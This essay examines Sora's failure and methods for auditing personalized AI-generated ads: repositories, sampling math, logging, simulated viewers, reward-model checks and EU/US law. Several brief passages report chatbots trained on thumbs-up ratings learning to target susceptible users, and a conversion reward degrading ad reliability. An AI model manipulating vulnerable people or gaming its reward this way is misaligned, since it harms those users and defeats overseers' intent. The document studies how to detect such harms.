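People didn't need the Sora app to watch Sora videos. Sacra's *Why Sora failed* argues that AI videos found their audience on Instagram and TikTok, which have billions of monthly users, while Sora had about five million. A viewer who enjoyed a Sora clip on Instagram added to Instagram's figures but not Sora's, so the app could have failed even if its videos were excellent.

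Sora's appeal also depended on other people staying. Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption* attributed its early lead over Vibes to jokes and to "cameos", which let users put their friends into a clip. A feed like that gets worse when friends leave. The novelty also wore off quickly. Sherwood News found that the most successful reposts all came in the first week or two after launch, when the app was widely discussed.

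Distrust can end a product before anyone finds out how compelling it is. In July 2026, Meta withdrew an Instagram tool that let people generate images by mentioning somebody's public account, and conceded that it had "missed the mark" (Miller, 2026, *Meta shuts down AI tool after backlash over public Instagram accounts*). Sora had copyright problems, and The Decoder's summary mentions a fear inside OpenAI that low-quality engagement videos would damage the company's reputation.

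All these explanations are plausible defenses of Karpathy's prediction, but they are less convincing for its extreme version. The newsletter that popularized his argument described hypothetical content 10 or 100 times as addictive as today's. Content like that ought to hold people's attention even if they have few friends on the app and it gets some bad press, yet Sora users spent about a seventh as long in the app each day as TikTok users did. That is decent evidence against the extreme version, at least for the models of 2025 with ordinary people writing the prompts. We can't infer much from it about a video model trained on watch time inside an app that people already use every day.

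Low retention may also mean that an app hooks people too well, since in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues people may quit for that reason. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he got "addicted" to TikTok while researching it for Sora, scrolled for three hours one Saturday and deleted it, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*. The rest of the headline gives the same reason for OpenAI's closure of Sora, but the article attributes the closure to Sora's use of computing power. If people had left Sora the way Altman left TikTok, one would expect long sessions followed by abrupt exits, but thirteen minutes a day looks more like boredom.

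If a generated feed beat TikTok, that result would be just as hard to interpret. *Meta used AI to make your Instagram feed harder to quit* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that Instagram's recommender got better at predicting what people would watch next and that, according to Meta, people spent more time scrolling as a result. The headline says this made the feed harder to quit, but total minutes can't show whether it did.

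If Meta carries out Zuckerberg's plan, it could test whether generated videos hold attention by withholding them from a random group of Instagram users for several months and comparing their viewing time with everyone else's. It could then ask both groups whether they regretted the time they spent watching.

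## How can content be audited when every viewer sees a different version?

A platform can test its generated content by withholding it from some users, but outsiders have to start with copies of what people saw. One copy is enough to study an ad that thousands of viewers get, but when software writes a new version for each viewer, a copy shows only what one person saw. The platform may also delete the original the same day.

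### How audits work when viewers see the same items

The most public source is the ad repository, an archive of the ads a platform has shown. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires one from platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Stress Testing Advertising Repositories* (2026), by the Austrian research institute ÖIAT, lists what each entry must include: the ad's content, who ordered and paid for it, when it ran, the main targeting criteria and how many people it reached. An auditor can, for example, look up one company's loan ads and check whether any targeted young people.

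Auditors also use test accounts. They give each account an age, a location and some habits, scroll through its feed, and record what appears. Kapwing did a simple version when it counted AI-made videos among the first 500 Shorts on a new YouTube account. If two accounts differ only in age and only one keeps getting gambling ads, age is the likely reason. Generated ads make the comparison harder because even two identical accounts would get different ones, so auditors need many accounts of each kind to separate targeting from chance.

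Real users can instead donate their data by installing a browser extension that records their feed or by sending researchers the history that a platform lets them download. A downloaded history may contain only links. Researchers can use a link to watch an ordinary video, but not a personalized version that has been deleted. Volunteers therefore have to capture each item as it appears, which is harder on a phone than on a computer.

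Researchers can also ask the platform for its own records. These can cover people who would never volunteer, but only in as much detail as the platform kept. If it stored the clicks and deleted the ads, researchers might learn that a version got one click but not what it contained.

### Do ad repositories store every version?

Nobody outside the platforms can say for certain whether their ad archives hold every version of an ad. Article 39 of the DSA requires the archives to include the "content of the advertisement" but doesn't mention machine-made versions. The natural reading is that every version belongs in the archive, since each is presented to somebody. But a platform could also treat a whole campaign as one ad and store a few examples.

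The archives don't even hold every ordinary ad. In spring 2026, ÖIAT noted ads in the feeds of Meta, TikTok, Google and Snapchat, then searched for them in each company's archive. None of the four archives was fully reliable. Most of the Snapchat ads were missing. Some ads disappeared from Meta's archive after a while, and searching for a phrase from an ad didn't always find it. TikTok's archive had the videos but left out their descriptions, hashtags and links. ÖIAT didn't test generated versions separately, but an archive that is missing ordinary ads probably doesn't hold all 240 versions that a marketer could make from one video.

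In dynamic creative optimization, an ad server picks or assembles the ad for each viewer, so the finished version may not exist until the page loads. Under industry guidance covered in PPC Land's *IAB Europe adds multilingual support to DSA transparency guidelines*, the server can at the same time attach the notice of who paid for the ad. The notice can therefore be correct even if nobody stores the ad. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) write in *The EU Digital Services Act* that it is still unclear how some of the law's basic terms apply to ad networks.

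The most relevant promise is TikTok's binding commitment to the Commission in December 2025 to archive the full ad "as it appears in users' feeds", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*. That wording seems to rule out storing only a template. TikTok had up to twelve months for some of the changes, and ÖIAT found in April that it had made none of them. The Commission also fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly over its ad repository.

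In November 2026, the European Commission asked for evidence to help it write technical guidelines for ad repositories (*EU seeks input on ad data rules to fight scams and disinformation*, The Brussels Times, 2026). The guidelines could settle whether one entry may represent thousands of versions of an ad.

Ad repositories also leave out ordinary chatbot replies and generated videos that nobody paid to promote. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, and OpenAI has until the end of December to comply, according to *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI must then archive ads, according to *Explaining VLOSE* (Rijo, 2026), but not the answers around them.

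### The sampling problem

Without a complete archive, auditors have to collect a sample. Suppose a harmful version reaches a share p of viewers. A random sample of n independent viewers includes at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3/p.

| Viewers who get a harmful version | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
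| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

One viewer in 100,000 sounds like very few, but on a platform with 400 million users it means 4,000 people.

The samples also have to be independent. If 200 test accounts each record 50 ads a day for a month, they collect 300,000 ads. But if the platform decides viewer by viewer who gets the harmful version, the auditors have sampled only 200 viewers, and their chance of finding it is 0.2%.

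Test accounts are even less likely to find a harm that depends on a trait they lack. Suppose 1% of users have recently gambled heavily, and one in 1,000 of those gets an ad urging them to win back their losses, so one user in 100,000 sees it. Accounts with no gambling history would never see the ad, even if auditors ran a million of them. About 3,000 accounts would be enough if they convincingly imitated heavy gamblers. Studies that rely on volunteers may also miss the ad, because people in trouble may be reluctant to share their screens. If heavy gamblers are a tenth as common among volunteers as among users, researchers would need about three million volunteers.

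Someone also has to recognize the harmful version. A sample of one ad from each of 300,000 viewers contains about three harmful ads. Software that catches 90% of harmful ads and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would typically catch at least two of the three, but it would also send reviewers about 3,000 false alarms.

Complaints become less useful too. If 1% of the people who see a harmful ad report it, a shared ad with 4,000 viewers gets 40 reports, which should attract a moderator's attention. If each viewer gets a different version, those 40 reports are spread across 40 versions.

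### Logging every version

The most direct remedy is for the platform to keep a record of everything it shows, along with the prompt, model version, targeting data and time. Auditors could then search for rare versions instead of relying on being shown one by chance.

Storage is cheap, so its cost is not a good reason to refuse. A 15-second video at 2 megabits per second takes up 3.75 megabytes. At 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing it for a year costs about a tenth of a cent, while Kapoor and Kumar estimated that making a personalized video costs about $1. Text costs far less to store. A platform could save even more by storing only the prompt, settings and random seed, since the same model can recreate the video from them. But it would have to keep old models running, and small software changes can alter the result, so storing the original is safer. Kuaishou already stores its generated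 videos so that it can reuse them.

A log is only useful if it is complete. ÖIAT cites reporting that suggests Meta deliberately removed fraudulent ads from its repository so that outside audits would find fewer. Auditors can check for omissions by comparing the log with ads that volunteers captured on their screens. If the platform leaves out 1% of versions at random, 299 captures give a 95% chance of catching at least one omission. A small panel is therefore much better at checking a log than at finding rare harms directly.

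But a dishonest platform could omit only the harmful versions from its log. If those reach one viewer in 100,000, the auditors again need about 300,000 captures. Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the log every day would help a little, because anyone who had kept a copy of an entry could prove that the platform later deleted it. It wouldn't help with versions that the platform never logged.

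### Querying the generator with simulated viewers

Auditors with access to the generator can request versions for viewers they invent. In the gambling example, about 3,000 requests with a heavy gambler's profile would probably produce the harmful ad. Auditors can also repeat a request many times, changing only one trait, such as age. Any consistent difference then comes from that trait, which is hard to establish with real users.

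This could catch behavior that ordinary safety tests miss. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, for example, the chatbots targeted susceptible users. Requests that included those users' backgrounds would have exposed this.

Choosing which viewers to simulate is difficult. Twenty yes-or-no traits make more than a million combinations, and real systems may describe a person with hundreds of numbers computed from past clicks. An auditor can't write a realistic list of such numbers by hand, but could start from real profiles with the identifying details removed. The generator may also respond to what a viewer did a minute ago, so the simulated viewer has to scroll and react as a person would.

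A platform could also give auditors a generator that behaves better than the one users get. Auditors who have a log can check for this by replaying real requests and seeing whether the results resemble what people saw. Even if the generator is the same, it may write ads that the delivery system never shows, so these tests show what viewers could receive but not how many receive it.

### Grouping versions by claim or technique

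Nobody can read a million ads, but they may contain only a few thousand different claims and tactics. Software can group the ads by claim or tactic, for example by putting every ad with a false deadline together, whatever the product, and reviewers can read a few from each group.

Suppose ten of the million versions in a log urge gamblers to chase their losses. Reading 10,000 at random gives about a 10% chance of finding any of the ten. If software sorts the versions into 2,000 groups and puts those ten in a group of their own, reviewers who read five from every group still read 10,000 versions but are certain to find some of the ten. If the software groups ads by product instead, the ten are mixed in with ordinary casino ads and most of this advantage is lost. The method depends on grouping by the right feature, which is easier for tactics that auditors already know.

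Groups also let auditors compare audiences. If false deadlines appear in 4% of the ads shown to people in debt and 0.5% of the ads shown to everyone else, the pattern is worth investigating even if no single ad looks alarming. But some exploits leave little trace in the content. A search for suspicious wording would miss a system that relies only on timing, like the adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues built.

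### Inspecting the objective and the reward model

Auditors can also examine what the generator's training rewards. They could take several thousand ads, add the false claim "only three left" to a copy of each, and compare the reward model's scores for the two versions. If the claim usually raises the score and nothing else penalizes it, training will probably make such claims more common. This test needs no viewers and can find problems before release. It could reveal one like Baidu's, where a conversion reward made ads less reliable.

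A reasonable-looking objective doesn't show that a system is safe. Training a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings, for example, seems harmless but can reward it for targeting susceptible users. A suspicious score also doesn't prove that people saw a bad ad, because a filter or an advertiser may have removed it. Companies have commercial reasons to keep reward models secret, too. X published its ranking code without the weights, the part an auditor would most want to see.

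### Measuring effects with randomized holdouts

A holdout experiment withholds generated or tailored content from a random group of users and compares them with other users. This works even if no two people see the same version, because it tests the system as a whole. If 20% of the holdout group and 21% of other users regret a recent purchase, surveying about 26,000 people in each group gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

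Holdouts are bad at finding rare harms. Suppose the gambling ad costs each person it reaches €1,000, but the average loss across all users is one cent. If spending has a standard deviation of €100, auditors would need more than 1.5 billion people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that loss. Among heavy gamblers alone, the average loss is €1, and about 157,000 people in each group would be enough. But auditors would have to suspect in advance that the ad was harming heavy gamblers, and a complete log is the best place to find evidence for that suspicion.

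Platforms routinely run experiments like this, but outsiders rarely see the results. The European Commission's *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (2026) concluded that the DSA had so far failed to increase transparency about whether platforms' measures against advertising harms work. Publishing holdout results would help provide that transparency without revealing anybody's personal feed.

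If regulators could require only one of these methods, logging would be the best choice. It makes the simulated requests more realistic, provides the versions that auditors group, and lets investigators trace a harm that a holdout detects. It also creates the greatest privacy risk.

### Tailored messages can reveal their viewers' data

An ad that begins "Sleeping badly since the divorce?" reveals something about the person who received it, even without a name. If the archive also shows that the ad reached one woman in her forties in a small town, her neighbors may be able to identify her. The prompt used to generate the ad could reveal much more, such as her searches or purchases.

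The DSA forbids ad repositories from containing personal data about the people to whom an ad "was or could have been presented" (as quoted by ÖIAT). For an ad made for one viewer, this rule conflicts with the duty to publish the ad's content. A platform could satisfy both by removing the personal details, but an auditor may need those details to see why the ad was manipulative. The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025) discuss how the two laws interact more generally.

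Access could vary by audience. The public might see groups of similar versions, with at least 100 viewers per group. Approved researchers could study redacted individual versions on a secure computer, and regulators could open the full log during an investigation. Viewers could look up what the platform showed them and why. The 100-viewer minimum would hide the rarest versions from the public, so approved researchers would have to look for those. Someone could still steal the log, which would show in detail what each person responds to. Deleting the log on a fixed date would limit the damage.

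### EU law in December 2026

EU law gives auditors several useful rights, but no rule in force clearly requires platforms to log every generated item. The ad archive requirement comes closest, but platforms must keep entries only until one year after the ad last ran, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 39 DSA*.

Article 40 of the DSA, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request a platform's internal data to study systemic risks in the EU. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data or if access would expose trade secrets, so a company that deletes the versions it showed viewers can object that it no longer has them. Regulators can also require platforms to explain the design, logic and testing of their algorithms.

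The rules for political ads are stricter. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) defines a political advertisement as "an instance of political advertising", which suggests that each generated version counts separately. Very large platforms must keep every political ad available in a repository until seven years after it last ran. Journalists, vetted researchers, election observers and some civil society groups can request further records. Using personal data to target people requires their explicit consent, and profiling with sensitive data such as political opinions is illegal. The regulation requires platforms to disclose whether AI helped target or deliver an ad, but not whether AI wrote it.

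The regulation has applied in full since October 10, 2025, but the EU's common repository opened a year later, and only as a voluntary pilot, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026). Meta and Google, two of the biggest sellers in the market the repository is meant to cover, stopped accepting political ads in the EU before the rules fully applied.

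Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation. In both cases, the system must materially distort people's behavior in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers effects as well as aims, so a company might break it with a generator that learned manipulation from click data, although the word "purposefully" leaves room for argument. A feed that wastes half an hour of someone's evening probably doesn't cause enough harm to be banned. Auditors could use a holdout to help prove that a system changed people's decisions, and a log to see which techniques it used.

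These bans have applied since February 2, 2025, as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms. That law, which amends the AI Act, makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for supervising AI built into very large platforms. The office can order a company to give it access to such a system, explain the system and keep the data needed to check compliance, so it could make a platform keep the versions it generates and their prompts. The office began using its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

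Disclosure rules under Article 50 took effect the same day. Chatbots must tell users they are AI, companies that publish deepfakes must label them, and generated content must carry a machine-readable mark, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Generators already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to add the marks. The marks should help auditors count generated items in a feed, but they don't record whom an item targeted or what the generator was optimizing.

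Visible labels can lower clicks, but they don't identify manipulation. In Tech Policy Press's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, critics point out that a label doesn't show whether content is accurate or misleading, and that a message can still persuade people who know AI made it.

On November 11, 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which is not yet law. It would prohibit online traders from designing interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It would also stop traders from using sensitive data to target ads, and from targeting ads at people they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. The Commission's impact assessment had favored a broader ban on personalized ads that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, but the blog notes that the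 proposed advertising article leaves it out.

### US state rules

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's ad repositories, and state laws mostly require disclosure. New York's law on synthetic performers, in force since June 2026, requires advertisers to disclose any AI-made performer they know is in an ad. California requires political committees to label ads that AI generated or substantially altered. A 2025 amendment scheduled California's AI Transparency Act to take effect on August 2, 2026. The act requires large AI providers to put hidden marks in generated images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool, but unlike the EU's rule, it doesn't cover text.

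Washington State law comes closer to what an auditor needs. It requires companies that sell political ads to let the public inspect records of who paid for each ad and, for online ads, information about the audience. The law doesn't apply to commercial ads, where companies have gone furthest in generating different versions for different viewers.
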